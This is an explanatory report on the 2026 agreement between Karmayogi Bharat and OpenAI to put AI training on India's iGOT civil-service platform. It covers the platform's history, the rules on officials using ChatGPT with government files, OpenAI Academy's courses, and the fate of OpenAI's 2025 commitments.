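# The agreement between Karmayogi Bharat and OpenAI on AI training for India's civil servants

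## Mission Karmayogi and the iGOT training platform since 2020

On 21 October 2026, Karmayogi Bharat and OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, announced a memorandum of understanding on AI training for India's civil services. Karmayogi Bharat is the government-owned company that runs iGOT Karmayogi, India's online training platform for officials. According to Rediff's *Karmayogi Bharat And OpenAI Partner For AI Capacity Building In Civil Services* (2026), the platform will offer central and state government staff material from OpenAI Academy, OpenAI's programme of free courses and events on using AI.

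Karmayogi Bharat and OpenAI have a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of what they intend to do together that courts will not usually enforce. Their press release, carried in Odisha Diary's *Karmayogi Bharat and OpenAI Collaborate to Advance Future-Ready Capacity Building* (2026), links the memorandum to the aims of Mission Karmayogi, the national programme for training civil servants that the Indian cabinet approved in September 2020. In Hindu thought, a *karmayogi* is roughly someone who treats work as a selfless discipline. The iGOT platform, the company Karmayogi Bharat and most of the rules that will apply to OpenAI's material come from this programme.

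### From rules to roles

The government said the programme was meant to improve public services by preparing officials better. The cabinet's announcement, PMIndia's *Cabinet approves "Mission Karmayogi"*, put the number of officials in India at more than 20 million and proposed an online platform to train people on that scale. The government also wanted a uniform approach to training, with shared teachers and materials and one body supervising the central training institutes. Officials would learn at work as well as on courses elsewhere. In remarks quoted in The Wire's *Cabinet Approves Mission Karmayogi* (2020), Prakash Javadekar, then a cabinet minister, called the programme a "post-recruitment reform" that would give officers and employees a chance to improve their performance.

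The programme's slogan is a move from "rule based" to "role based" personnel management. In the cabinet's version, this concerns how officials are matched to jobs. Under a rule-based system, an official's grade, service and seniority largely determine the next posting. Under a role-based one, the government first describes each post by its role, activities and required competencies, then looks for a person whose competencies match. The same description determines training, so a post in a district health office, for example, would come with a list of what its holder has to know, and the holder's courses would fill the gaps. The cabinet expected that confirmation after probation, postings, the assignment of work and the advertising of vacancies would eventually be based on this list of competencies too.

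Officials have since given the phrase a second meaning. R. Balasubramaniam, a member of the Capacity Building Commission, the programme's standard-setting body, used it in April 2026 to describe how officials think. In a foreword to the commission's *Karmayogi Quality Framework* (2026), he argued that rules are necessary but never sufficient, and that an administrator's real work lies between what a rule provides and what a situation demands. Teaching that work in a half-hour video is much harder than teaching a procedure, and testing it is harder too.

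### Who runs the programme and who pays

A council under the Prime Minister sets the direction of Mission Karmayogi. Its members are ministers, state chief ministers and outside experts. Three bodies below the council carry out most of the work.

The Department of Personnel and Training (DoPT), part of the Ministry of Personnel, sets the training rules for central government employees. It can tell ministries what their staff must do on the platform, and it answers to Parliament for the programme. The Capacity Building Commission sets standards, and its tasks under the cabinet decision include helping the Prime Minister's council approve annual training plans, supervising the central training institutes, setting norms for mid-career training and advising on personnel policy.

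Karmayogi Bharat owns and operates iGOT (Integrated Government Online Training). The government incorporated it as a not-for-profit company on 31 January 2022, according to the Capacity Building Commission's *Karmayogi Bharat*. It manages the software, buys or makes courses, runs supervised tests, controls the data on learners' activity and holds the intellectual property on the government's behalf. The President of India holds all its shares, according to a tax notification extracted in TaxTMI's *Exemption from specified income U/s 10(46)*. In Indian practice, this means the central government owns the company. The notification also lists grants and subsidies among the company's sources of income.

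The other intended source of income is a yearly subscription that ministries and departments pay for each employee. For the first five years, 2020–21 to 2024–25, the cabinet set aside about 5.1 billion rupees to cover some 4.6 million central employees, and expected $50 million of it to come from multilateral assistance. That is about 1,100 rupees per employee over the five years, or roughly $15 at the 2020 exchange rate, which makes free material from an outside supplier attractive.

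State governments employ their own staff and run their own training institutes, so the central government brings them in through three-party memoranda between each state or territory, the Capacity Building Commission and Karmayogi Bharat. Himachal Pradesh's training secretary signed its memorandum first, and the Commission's secretary and Chhavi Bhardwaj, the chief executive of Karmayogi Bharat, signed later on the sidelines of the India AI Summit, according to a Commission notice. The government told Parliament that it had 27 such memoranda by 10 December 2025, in the Ministry of Personnel, Public Grievances and Pensions' *iGOT Mission Karmayogi Platform* (2025). By August 2026 it had 30, according to webindia123's *Over 1.7 crore users registered on iGOT Karmayogi platform* (a crore is 10 million).

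A state's staff can open accounts without the state signing a memorandum. By August 2026, all 36 states and territories were on the platform, including six that had not signed one. A memorandum adds what the ministry calls "systematic implementation", the extent of which probably varies a good deal from state to state.

### How a course gets onto iGOT

Central ministries, departments, other public organisations and state governments contribute most courses, according to Karmayogi Bharat's *Course Development Guideline* (2026). Training institutes, universities and other expert bodies can apply to the Commission or the company for a provider's account, according to the Uttarakhand health department's *iGOT Karmyogi*.

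DoPT planned for outside suppliers from early on. Its *Content Development* described iGOT as a future marketplace in which providers would compete for learners, with some courses free and others paid for in advance or by use. It said the platform could not start that way because Karmayogi Bharat would first have to make or buy enough good courses to attract users. Quality control would be strict at first, and the entry requirements would be loosened later. The Commission would validate outside providers before they could upload anything. Using lessons from a foreign AI company therefore departs less from DoPT's early plans than it appears to.

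Once a provider has an account, it builds the course and tags it with at least one entry from the government's list of competencies, which the platform later uses to match courses to posts. The provider divides the material into modules, ideally of 10 to 15 minutes with one idea each. Each module ends with a short quiz, and a final test covers the whole course. Karmayogi Bharat recommends a pass mark of at least 60% and, for a course of 30 to 40 minutes, a pool of 40 questions from which the platform draws at random. Questions are multiple choice, fill-in-the-blank or matching pairs, all of which a computer can mark. Maps must come from the Survey of India, the national mapping agency, and providers should not quote news reports or include anything a reader could not verify.

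A reviewer then reads the course and approves it for publication. The leader of a ministry, department or organisation on the platform appoints the reviewer, so a department can end up checking its own work. Karmayogi Bharat has also sought outside specialists to review courses, at 10,000 rupees for each piece of content up to an hour long, according to a tender notice on DevelopmentAid. Their work covers courses "already published or yet to be published", so some courses are open to learners before a specialist reviews them.

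The Commission's quality framework of April 2026 is an attempt to put the hard questions earlier. Before anyone writes a lesson, the proposer has to set out:

- the decisions at work that the course should improve
- the judgements that officials find difficult in making them
- the legal, organisational and money constraints
- what happens when an official decides badly
- the usual mistakes and blind spots

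Karmayogi Bharat approves or refuses the proposal based on those answers. The provider then writes a module-by-module plan, which reviewers examine before production starts. Subject specialists check the content, and the provider completes a legal and policy checklist, tests the finished course and uploads it. The minimum pass mark rises to 70%. Providers must revisit a course every 12 months, or within 30 days of a change in policy. A completion rate below 60% triggers an automatic review, and a provider whose courses keep failing can lose its place on the platform.

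The 12-month cycle looks slow for courses about AI tools, which change within months. The larger caveat is that the new procedure would not cover the whole platform before January 2027, counting from April 2026. The Commission planned a three-month pilot on one or two competencies and full use only from the ninth month. The catalogue grew from about 3,700 courses in December 2025 to more than 5,600 in August 2026, or around eight new courses a day. Most of the courses officials can now take were added under the older, lighter checks.

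### How an official takes one

Officials need an account to use iGOT. Those with a government email address can register and start immediately, while others must wait for an administrator in their department to approve the request, according to the Capacity Building Commission's *Registration and Onboarding Guidelines for First-Time Users of the iGOT Platform* (2025). Departments can also create accounts in bulk by uploading lists of their staff.

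After logging in, officials find their prescribed courses under "My iGOT". DoPT's *Guidelines for Mandatory Course Selection and Comprehensive Assessment Upload on iGOT Karmayogi* (2025) require ministries to choose at least six courses for staff at each level, from the most junior office workers to joint secretaries and above. Each course must last at least 30 minutes and end with a test, so six courses take at least three hours a year. The system uses the post recorded in an official's profile, so officials who change jobs will not see the right list until they update their profile.

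Learners browse for everything else on the platform. They can search by topic, competency or provider, and rate a course afterwards, according to the user manual from iGOT Karmayogi (2025). The platform also has a starter package for new recruits, Karmayogi Prarambh, which Prime Minister Narendra Modi recommended to an intake of more than 51,000 in September 2026, according to webindia123's *Over 1.7 crore employees onboarded on 'iGOT Karmayogi'* (2026).

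The official watches the videos, answers the quizzes and sits the final test, and the platform then issues a certificate. It also awards "Karma Points", which are meant to encourage people to keep going, according to Digital India's *Mission Karmayogi*. Central employees now have a stronger incentive, because DoPT has made the prescribed courses part of their annual appraisal.

### Who the 17 million are

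iGOT opened in 2022 and grew slowly at first. It had 300,000 registered users in January 2023, according to Lokmat Times. A presentation at India's National Conference on e-Governance, NCeG (2024), put the number at 4.28 million in September 2024. Registrations passed 10 million in May 2025, as the ministry announced in a statement carried in The Tribune's *iGOT Karmayogi crosses landmark of 1 crore registered users*. So the total more than doubled in under nine months, before DoPT issued its appraisal order in July 2025.

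The ministry reported 14.1 million users on 10 December 2025. Central Chronicle's *Mission Karmayogi onboards 1.49 crore users, strengthens civil services* (2026) gives 14.9 million for 6 February 2026, and Deccan Chronicle's *Govt Prioritising AI, Digital Skills Training for Civil Servants* (2026) gives more than 17 million by 29 July. Officials were still using the July figure in September and October, so it is best treated as a minimum. Compared with the cabinet's estimate of 20 million officials in 2020, it also suggests that registration is close to its limit and will be a poor measure of further progress.

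The Indian Administrative Service and the other elite services that recruit by national examination make up a small fraction of the civil servants the platform serves. Central, state and territorial employees can all register, as can contract workers and the staff of autonomous public bodies, and the platform also serves local government. In May 2025 more than 60% of users came from the states and territories. That share has probably risen, because even if all 4.6 million central employees in the cabinet's 2020 estimate had accounts, more than 12 million accounts would belong to other people. The eastern state of Odisha alone had 431,725 accounts by August 2026.

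The iGOT framework is also expanding. In October 2026 the tribal affairs ministry and Karmayogi Bharat agreed to build a training platform within it for 154,000 volunteers, many of them in villages, who help deliver welfare programmes, according to Hindustan Times' *Tribal affairs ministry, Karmayogi Bharat join hands to train 1.54 lakh volunteers* (2026; a lakh is 100,000).

The figure of 17 million users does not measure how many people have learned anything. A department can add thousands of users in an afternoon by uploading its staff list, even if none of them has opened a course. Others register for a single event. The Commission wrote its 2025 registration guidelines for a one-day training programme whose participants needed an account to record their attendance. The government also publishes the number of course completions, but one official can account for dozens of them. In its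 replies to Parliament of December 2025 and August 2026, the ministry gave the number of users and the number of completions, but not the number of users who had completed at least one course.

The Capacity Building Commission wrote in its quality framework that "completion rates tell us a learner reached the end of a course" and that test scores show only that people could recall what they had just heard. Three to six months after a course, the Commission wants supervisors and colleagues to report whether the official's work has changed. It scheduled the first behaviour tracking for the second phase of the rollout, between the third and sixth months.

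## Rules on using ChatGPT in Indian government offices since January 2025

Most Indian officials may use a public chatbot such as ChatGPT at work if they keep internal papers and citizens' personal details out of it. No single rule states this, but it is the most reasonable reading of several rules from different bodies, some written before ChatGPT existed. The main exception is the finance ministry, which gave its staff a stricter instruction. Most officials can therefore use what they learn in a ChatGPT course fairly freely on a speech or a published scheme, but hardly at all on a confidential file.

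### The finance ministry's instruction

On 29 January 2025, the finance ministry's Department of Expenditure advised staff to strictly avoid using AI tools on office devices, citing the risk to the confidentiality of government data and documents. Its note, quoted in capage.in's *Finance Ministry directs staff to avoid AI tools like ChatGPT, DeepSeek*, named ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek as examples. The finance secretary, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, had approved the note, according to People Matters' *ChatGPT, DeepSeek banned as Finance Ministry tightens AI security policies*. Three ministry officials confirmed that it was genuine, according to Dawn's *India's finance ministry asks employees to avoid AI tools like ChatGPT, DeepSeek*.

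The department phrased this as advice, but much of the press called it a ban, and a junior employee would probably read it as one. According to A2Z Taxcorp's *Finance Ministry advises against using AI tools like ChatGPT and DeepSeek*, the advice went to all six of the ministry's departments. It does not apply to other ministries.

The instruction covers devices, although the stated concern is protecting information. Read literally, it bars an official from using ChatGPT on an office computer even to correct the grammar of a published press release, while leaving it to other rules to bar uploading a confidential file from a personal phone. Its main sentence makes no exception for Indian tools or for paid accounts with stronger privacy terms.

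The ministry does not appear to have withdrawn the note. Vision IAS's *Red flags in Govt* (2025), which summarises an Indian Express report for civil service exam candidates, still listed it as a ban in November 2025. That is weak evidence for the position a year later, so a finance ministry employee who wants to practise on an office computer would be wise to ask first.

### What ministers told Parliament

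In November 2024, two months before the note, three members of the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, raised officials' use of foreign apps, including ChatGPT. They asked whether officials were sharing secret files through them, and which orders allowed it. Jitin Prasada, a junior minister at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), gave one general answer to all five parts of the question. His reply, MeitY's *Use of Applications and AI Tools for Official Purposes* (2024), pointed to the government's own email and electronic file systems and to its manual on handling confidential papers. He also mentioned the "safe and trusted" part of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, which was developing Indian tools and frameworks. He cited no order allowing or banning ChatGPT.

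That part of the mission has about 205 million rupees, or 0.2% of the five-year budget of nearly 104 billion, according to figures in the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026).

On 27 March 2025, Jitendra Singh, the minister of state for personnel, told the Rajya Sabha that there was "no specific prohibition" on AI tools in any government department, according to ThePrint's *No specific prohibition on use of AI-based tools by govt depts*. He expected officials to protect confidential information, and said that they had to follow security instructions from MeitY, the home ministry and other authorities. His statement appears to conflict with the finance ministry's note of two months earlier, unless he meant that no ban covered the whole government, which would leave a ministry free to impose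 its own.

Singh also said that his ministry, which includes DoPT, kept no data on officials' use of AI, so the people who set the training rules did not know how many officials were already using ChatGPT. DoPT had held a training session, apparently on tools like ChatGPT, some months before the finance ministry's note, according to the BOOM article *India's Finance Ministry Urges Employees To Avoid AI Tools Like ChatGPT, DeepSeek*.

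The government took the same line in July 2026, after a media report that MeitY had told ministries not to deploy cybersecurity models from OpenAI and its American rival Anthropic. The government's Press Information Bureau called the report fake and said MeitY had issued no direction or advisory against using either company, according to webindia123's *PIB Fact Check debunks report of MeitY advisory against OpenAI, Anthropic use* (2026). The denial is good evidence that no general ban existed three months before the memorandum, but it does not give anyone permission to upload files.

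### Which rules bind officials

The firmest rules are older ones on computer security. The National Informatics Centre, the government's information technology agency, wrote its *Cyber Security Guidelines for Government Employees* for everyone who works in a government ministry or department, including temporary and contract staff. The guidelines allow only software that the organisation's chief information security officer has approved. They also forbid using outside scanning apps for internal documents and outside email services for official messages. Heads of departments and their security officers decide what to do about breaches.

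These guidelines do not mention chatbots. A ChatGPT program installed on an office computer clearly needs approval, but it is less clear whether a chatbot opened in a web browser counts as an "application".

*Cyber Security Do and Don'ts*, posted by the government laboratory CSIO, includes a version of a shorter NIC list. It tells staff not to put internal or confidential government files on any non-government cloud service. Business Standard's *Govt employees asked not to use third-party VPN, Google Drive and Dropbox* reported the list in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. On any ordinary reading, OpenAI's servers are a non-government cloud service, so the rule covers uploading such files to ChatGPT. The longer guidelines omit this rule, so an official who had read only those could miss it.

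More recent documents address AI explicitly, but mostly as advice. MeitY published its India AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. Their practical part is for industry, developers and regulators, according to Indian Infrastructure's *MeitY unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI mission*. It therefore doesn't cover officials who want to use AI for tasks such as writing a letter. MeitY's secretary said at the time that the ministry preferred to use existing laws "wherever possible".

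In a blueprint of 25 May 2026, India's national computer emergency team recommended that organisations restrict uploads of sensitive information to public AI platforms, write policies on acceptable use, train their staff and have people check what AI tools produce (CERT-In, 2026). CERT-In addressed these recommendations to organisations, so they affect individual officials mainly when a department turns them into an order. It is unclear how many departments have done so.

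The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 will add a duty for departments. It makes an organisation responsible for the personal data it holds, even when a supplier processes that data, and requires a valid contract with the supplier. An employee's free ChatGPT account does not give the organisation such a contract. But the Act has broad exemptions for the state, and its main duties start only in May 2027, under the timetable the government set in November 2025.

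States can write rules for their own staff. In September 2026 the police chief of Madhya Pradesh, Kailash Makwana, issued 24 points on social media to the state's force. *MP Cops Barred From Making Reels In Uniform* (Choudhury, 2026) reported that one of them forbids officers to scan, screenshot or share confidential documents on AI tools such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. This rule is better targeted than the finance ministry's instruction because it covers confidential documents on any device, including a personal phone, and leaves officers free to use a chatbot for harmless work.

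### A grievance file in a consumer account

Suppose a widow complains to a district welfare office that her pension has stopped. Her 12-page file contains her letter, her bank details, a doctor's note, two internal comments and her Aadhaar number, a 12-digit ID for Indian residents. A clerk wants a summary and a draft reply, and has a free ChatGPT account under a personal email address.

The clerk scans the pages with a phone app, which already breaks the NIC guidelines if the app is an outside one, and then uploads the scan to ChatGPT. The scan goes to servers that OpenAI controls, possibly outside India, and a copy stays in the clerk's chat history. The department has no record of this copy and cannot delete it. If the clerk changes jobs, the copy remains in the clerk's account. Under its usual consumer terms, OpenAI may also use the conversation to train later models unless the clerk has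 switched that setting off, and its staff may read some conversations when they investigate abuse.

*Tips for safe and secure use of generative AI in governance*, published on the government-backed information portal Vikaspedia, treats entering a citizen's identifying details into a public AI tool as a data breach in itself. *Cyber Hygiene for Government Employees* (2025), a handbook supported by MeitY, lists Aadhaar numbers and health records among the information that staff must protect.

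The draft reply could also be wrong, because chatbots sometimes invent facts. Vikaspedia warns that they may make up legal precedents or the numbers of government orders. An official who relies on such an answer in a legal notice can face disciplinary action. The widow could lose weeks trying to follow an instruction that does not exist.

Vikaspedia recommends masking personal data by hand before using the tool. The clerk could instead leave out the file and ask for a polite letter explaining how to restart a pension that stopped because a certificate was missing. This would produce a usable draft while revealing almost nothing about the widow. To get a summary of her file, however, the clerk would have to mask all 12 pages first, which may take longer than reading them.

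With an enterprise or government account, the department rather than the individual official signs the contract, decides which staff have access and how long the supplier keeps their conversations, and can close an account when someone leaves. Suppliers of such accounts, including OpenAI, generally do not train their models on customers' material by default. The widow's file still goes to an outside company, so the department would also have to approve this use under its security rules.

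Storing data in India makes it easier for Indian courts and inspectors to reach the saved copy, which is why OpenAI's plans for data centres in India matter. But a company can still process that data in another country, and American courts can order an American company to hand over data it controls abroad. To find out who can read a file, a department has to ask where the servers are, who runs them and who holds the encryption keys.

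### Restriction or supervised use

The finance ministry argues for restriction to protect confidential documents. According to Vision IAS, officials also feared that a foreign company could work out an official's intentions from a series of prompts and map the priorities and weaknesses of senior people. Bordoloi (2025), in *GoI afraid of using foreign GenAI in absence of Indian ones*, gives the example of a senior defence ministry official who repeatedly asks a chatbot about the range and capabilities of hypersonic missiles. Together, the questions would show what the ministry is thinking about, even if the official shared no secret documents and masked any names.

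Bordoloi, a technology writer, nevertheless argues that the government can use foreign models with safeguards, and proposes five ways to do so. Singh, the personnel minister, justified leaving AI tools open to departments by citing the tools' "great potential" in services for citizens when he addressed Parliament. A practical argument is that officials who cannot use a chatbot on an office computer can use one on their phones, where the department cannot see it. CERT-In seems to expect this, since it told organisations to look for "shadow or unauthorised AI usage".

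The worry about prompts is serious for people who work on defence, diplomacy or the budget, but much weaker for the clerk with the pension file, whose questions would tell a foreign company little of strategic value. This favours different rules for different posts, and the government may be moving that way. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported on 9 November that the government might ask critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to prioritise Indian models and avoid the most advanced foreign ones. Ministries have also discussed keeping official systems disconnected from foreign AI platforms until Indian tools are ready, according to Drishti IAS, another publisher for examination candidates.

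### Indian tools for officials

Maharashtra has gone furthest in offering officials a replacement. In August 2026 the state approved Indus, a set of AI tools from the Bengaluru company Sarvam AI, for about 2,500 officials across its departments, according to Open Magazine's *Maharashtra Puts AI to Work*. Officials can use Indus to draft notes and replies, summarize or translate long documents, look for patterns in data and make old scanned records searchable. It handles 22 languages, including Marathi, the state's main language.

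Sarvam says that Indus runs entirely on audited infrastructure in India and that the state can inspect the systems. If so, the clerk's file would stay in the country under an arrangement the state had approved. The draft could still contain an invented order number, so most of what a good ChatGPT course teaches about framing a request and checking the answer would also apply to Indus.

It is less clear what a central government employee can use. The secure email and file systems that Prasada mentioned in 2024 are for sending and storing documents, and do not replace a chatbot. Prokerala's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, launched Chariot-1 on 26 November 2026. Chariot-1 consists of a language model and a speech generator, which an Indian company developed under the IndiaAI Mission. Others can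 build products on these models, but a department would still need a finished, approved product before its staff could use it with their files.

New national rules may take a while. On 8 October 2026 the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw promised an AI consultation paper within a month. The paper was overdue by 6 December, and MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

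## OpenAI Academy and OpenAI's first agreement with the Indian government, June 2025

On 5 June 2025, about 16 months before the October 2026 memorandum, OpenAI signed a memorandum with the Indian government's IndiaAI Mission in which it promised training material for iGOT. The agreement also covered student hackathons, credits for start-ups and teacher training. The public record does not show that any OpenAI course reached iGOT before the second memorandum, and the available evidence suggests that none did.

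### How OpenAI Academy developed

OpenAI Academy began in September 2024 as a support programme for software developers and organisations working on social problems, starting in low- and middle-income countries. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the OpenAI Academy* (2024), participants would get advice from the company's staff and a share of $1 million in API credits, which pay for using its models in other software.

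In March 2025 OpenAI opened a free website for a much wider public, including teachers, job-seekers and small business owners (*Scaling the OpenAI Academy*, 2025). The site offered dozens of hours of video and live events, all in English and without certificates, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches free learning platform for AI skills*. The Academy was roughly the same when the Indian government signed up to it three months later.

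OpenAI added structured courses later, releasing three on using AI at work in June 2026. On 21 September it added learning paths for developers, managers and education, according to Blake's *OpenAI Academy Adds Four Role-Based Learning Paths* (2026). That month OpenAI said that the Academy had held more than 250 events and over 4 million people had engaged with its content, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Academy Marks Two Years, Launches Community Trainer Program* (2026). "Engaged" could mean watching a single video, and Blake noted that OpenAI had not published enrolment figures.

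### What the courses teach

By October 2026 the Academy had 14 courses, according to OpenAI's guide *OpenAI Academy courses*. They are self-paced and free to anyone with a ChatGPT account. Each takes between 30 minutes and three hours, and all 14 together take about 18 hours.

| Group | Courses | Total time | OpenAI products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply AI at work | 3 | 3.5 to 4.25 hours | ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work |
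| Build with AI | 8 | about 10 hours | OpenAI API, Codex |
| Lead AI adoption | 1 | 3 hours | none in particular |
| Teach and learn with AI | 2 | 1.5 hours | ChatGPT |

The first group would suit most officials best. *AI Foundations*, which takes 60 to 75 minutes, covers how to write a clear request, give the chatbot useful background and check its answer. Learners apply this to routine tasks such as drafting, summarising and preparing for meetings. In *Applied AI Foundations*, they turn a request that worked once into a procedure they can repeat. For example, an office that answers hundreds of similar letters might write down which facts the chatbot needs, which tool to use and where a person must check the draft. *Agents and Workflows* teaches people to give longer tasks to agents, which are AI programs that carry out several steps on their own, and to limit what the agents do.

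Thirteen of the 14 courses focus on an OpenAI product. Some of the skills they teach, such as writing a clear request and checking the answer, are useful with any chatbot, including the Indian-made Indus tools that Maharashtra approved for its officials. But the three courses on Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, are much less useful to someone who does not have it.

OpenAI is open about the commercial link. In *New OpenAI Academy courses for the next era of work* (2026), it wrote, "We view learning as part of deployment", and said that the Academy should shorten the distance between deployment and value. Blake says the free training is partly a way to create demand, because people who learn on OpenAI's tools are more likely to choose its paid services later. This argument is strongest for the eight developer courses, which teach people to build with those tools, but an official who spends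 an hour on *AI Foundations* learns little that would make it hard to switch to another chatbot.

A bigger problem for iGOT is that none of the 14 courses is specifically for government staff. OpenAI wrote most of them for companies, developers and education. *AI Foundations* covers responsible use, but its advice to add useful context needs a warning for Indian officials, because the most useful context is often a file they must keep out of a personal ChatGPT account. Karmayogi Bharat or a ministry would have to add that warning, along with examples from Indian administrative work.

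### Tests, badges and certifications

Each course has an optional test of 10 to 20 questions drawn at random from a bank of 50. A learner who finishes the course and scores at least 80% earns a digital badge. OpenAI's pass mark is higher than the Capacity Building Commission's new minimum of 70% for iGOT courses.

But people who fail can try again with a new selection of questions. After three attempts at a 20-question test, a learner would on average have seen nearly 80% of the bank, so retaking the test and remembering the questions would help a lot. The badge is therefore not strong evidence that someone can use a chatbot well on a real file.

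Learners who pass every course in one of three series (foundations, Codex or the API) also receive a certificate of completion. OpenAI says that neither the badges nor these certificates are "certifications", a word it reserves for a separate scheme.

OpenAI released that scheme's first two courses in December 2025, according to *Launching our first OpenAI Certifications courses* (2025). One, also called *AI Foundations*, ran inside ChatGPT, which tutored learners, set practice tasks and gave feedback. OpenAI tested it with employers such as Walmart and Accenture and with the office of the governor of Delaware. People who finished it would earn a certification, and could work towards a fuller one through more courses and a practical project. The other, *ChatGPT Foundations for Teachers*, appeared on Coursera, an American online course platform. OpenAI aimed to certify 10 million Americans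 by 2030.

In February 2026 OpenAI said it would expand the certifications in India, with the IT company Tata Consultancy Services as the first participating organisation outside the United States, according to *Introducing OpenAI for India* (2026). The announcement concerned the certifications, not the Academy's courses. An official who passes the Academy's version of *AI Foundations* gets a badge, which is not guaranteed to count towards a certification later.

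### What OpenAI promised in June 2025

OpenAI and the IndiaAI Mission signed their memorandum at an event in New Delhi that also launched OpenAI Academy India, the Academy's first expansion outside the United States. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, and Abhishek Singh, a senior official at MeitY, posed with the signed document in a photograph published by Kumar (2025), in *OpenAI Academy launched in India in partnership with IndiaAI Mission*. According to that article and Daily Excelsior's *OpenAI, IndiaAI launch OpenAI Academy to drive AI learning across India*, OpenAI agreed to:

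- put its educational material on the platform of FutureSkills, the IndiaAI Mission's training arm
- provide material for iGOT, in English and Hindi at first and in four more Indian languages later
- hold webinars, and workshops in six cities
- give up to $100,000 in API credits to 50 start-ups or fellows approved by the IndiaAI Mission
- run hackathons in seven states for about 25,000 students, and invite the winners to an OpenAI developer event abroad
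- support the training of one million teachers in using generative AI

The press reports do not specify whether the $100,000 in credits was for each start-up, for a total of up to $5 million, or shared among all 50, for $2,000 each. ETV Bharat put the number of teachers at 100,000, while the other two articles put it at one million. The reports also omit any deadlines, the names of the four additional languages, and the number of courses iGOT would receive.

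### What happened to the other promises

The hackathons are the best documented. OpenAI Academy organised a "buildathon" with NxtWave, an Indian technology training company, in which students would take an online workshop, submit ideas and then build a working product in 48 hours at a regional event. The organisers aimed to reach more than 25,000 students in seven states, according to their press release in The Tribune. The Delhi event, held under the IndiaAI name on 22 November 2025, drew over 500 students, according to Education21's *500 Student Innovators Build AI Prototypes* (2025).

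OpenAI therefore kept at least part of this promise. Seven regional events of that size would involve about 3,500 students, so most of the 25,000 would have had to take part online. There appears to be no published total showing whether they did.

There is no similar record of workshops in six cities. In October 2026, the only events on OpenAI's Academy page for India were three of the buildathons, in Delhi, Tamil Nadu and Rajasthan. The page also had a recording of an online training session for developers and some videos on using ChatGPT to create content. It showed 3,998 members. In February 2026, OpenAI had counted more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in India.

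However, the page is an unreliable record of what took place. It dated all three buildathons to June 2025, although OpenAI had planned to hold the events between July and November. Those dates had not been corrected more than a year later, so the workshops may have taken place without being added to the page.

The promise to train a million teachers was by far the largest, and nothing public shows that OpenAI has come close to meeting it. Later in 2025 the company launched a Learning Accelerator for Indian education with IIT Madras, a leading engineering institute, and other partners, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Unveils Learning Accelerator, India-First Initiative; Partners with IIT Madras, Others*. OpenAI may have meant to reach teachers through this program. Its own course for teachers, Coursera's *ChatGPT Foundations for Teachers*, had 30,750 learners worldwide by about May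 2026, roughly 3% of a million. OpenAI or its partners may have trained many more Indian teachers in person, but they do not seem to have published a number.

There is no clear public record of the start-up credits or the FutureSkills material. This is only weak evidence that the credits were not issued, because OpenAI could have added them to 50 accounts without telling anyone else. Courses on a public training platform would be easier to notice, because they are meant to attract learners.

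Progress on languages also looks slow. In June 2026 the Hindi version of OpenAI's Academy page had some navigation text in Hindi, but the course titles and descriptions were still in English. OpenAI may have prepared separate Hindi material for the government. If it did not, many of the state employees who make up most of iGOT's users would find the courses hard to use.

### OpenAI courses on iGOT before October 2026

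The best evidence on iGOT is a list of the titles of 176 of its courses on AI and other new technologies, which a minister gave Parliament on 13 March 2026, nine months after the first memorandum. FinTech BizNews reproduced the list in *AI Capabilities Fit To Local Languages, Use-Cases* (2026). None of the titles mentions OpenAI or matches an Academy course. Four mention ChatGPT, but any provider can teach a course about ChatGPT. The Wadhwani Foundation, a non-profit that supplies courses to iGOT, advertised a ChatGPT course of its own for government staff in *Unlock the Future of Government Excellence with GenAI*.

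The minister's list did not name providers, so one of those four courses could in theory have come from OpenAI. The list may also have been incomplete or used a loose definition of the subject, since two days earlier another minister had put the number of such courses at 105, according to GConnect's *Government Prioritising AI Upskilling of Employees Through iGOT Karmayogi Platform*.

A shorter government list from the same month, Tea Board's *Indicative List of AI courses* (2026), does name providers. It recommends 19 courses from suppliers including Microsoft, IIT Madras and the Wadhwani Foundation, and separately lists others, including one from Google. Neither list includes a course from OpenAI. The lists are only a selection, but they show that large American technology companies could get courses onto iGOT or its marketplace, the part of the platform that leads to outside courses. If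 OpenAI had supplied an introduction to AI for officials by then, the government would have had good reason to recommend it.

OpenAI did not mention iGOT in its long announcement about India in February 2026 either, although it described its certifications there and more than 100,000 ChatGPT licences for educational institutions. In October 2026, according to Odisha Diary, the two parties to the new memorandum wrote that Academy resources "will be made available" on iGOT. This wording suggests that the resources were not yet on the platform, although companies sometimes announce an existing arrangement as if it were new.

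It is very likely, but not certain, that iGOT had no course of OpenAI's own when the second memorandum was announced. One could have appeared between March and October, or OpenAI could have supplied a few videos for another provider's course. Officials might also have reached OpenAI's course for teachers through the marketplace, which includes some Coursera courses.

It is unclear why the first promise stalled. One possible reason is that the IndiaAI Mission signed the memorandum, but Karmayogi Bharat, which is under a different ministry, runs iGOT. OpenAI would have needed Karmayogi Bharat's cooperation to publish anything there.

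There was also a technical obstacle, at least for the newer courses. According to OpenAI, organisations could not copy Academy courses onto their own learning platforms in October 2026. The company was preparing versions in SCORM, a common file format for moving courses between training platforms, but had no release date. Until those were available, OpenAI would have to make a special version for iGOT, or Karmayogi Bharat would have to send officials to OpenAI's website. Officials would need a ChatGPT account to start a course there, and OpenAI's contractor would record their progress. iGOT would then need a way to get those records before it could add the course to an official's training history.

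## Compulsory online courses and the growth of AI courses, July 2025 to September 2026

On 4 July 2025, DoPT made a set of iGOT courses compulsory for central government employees and decided that the results would appear in their annual appraisals. The order does not require anyone to study AI, because each ministry chooses its own courses. But it gives staff a reason to use iGOT, and the number of AI courses on the platform has grown since then.

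### Who must take courses, and how many

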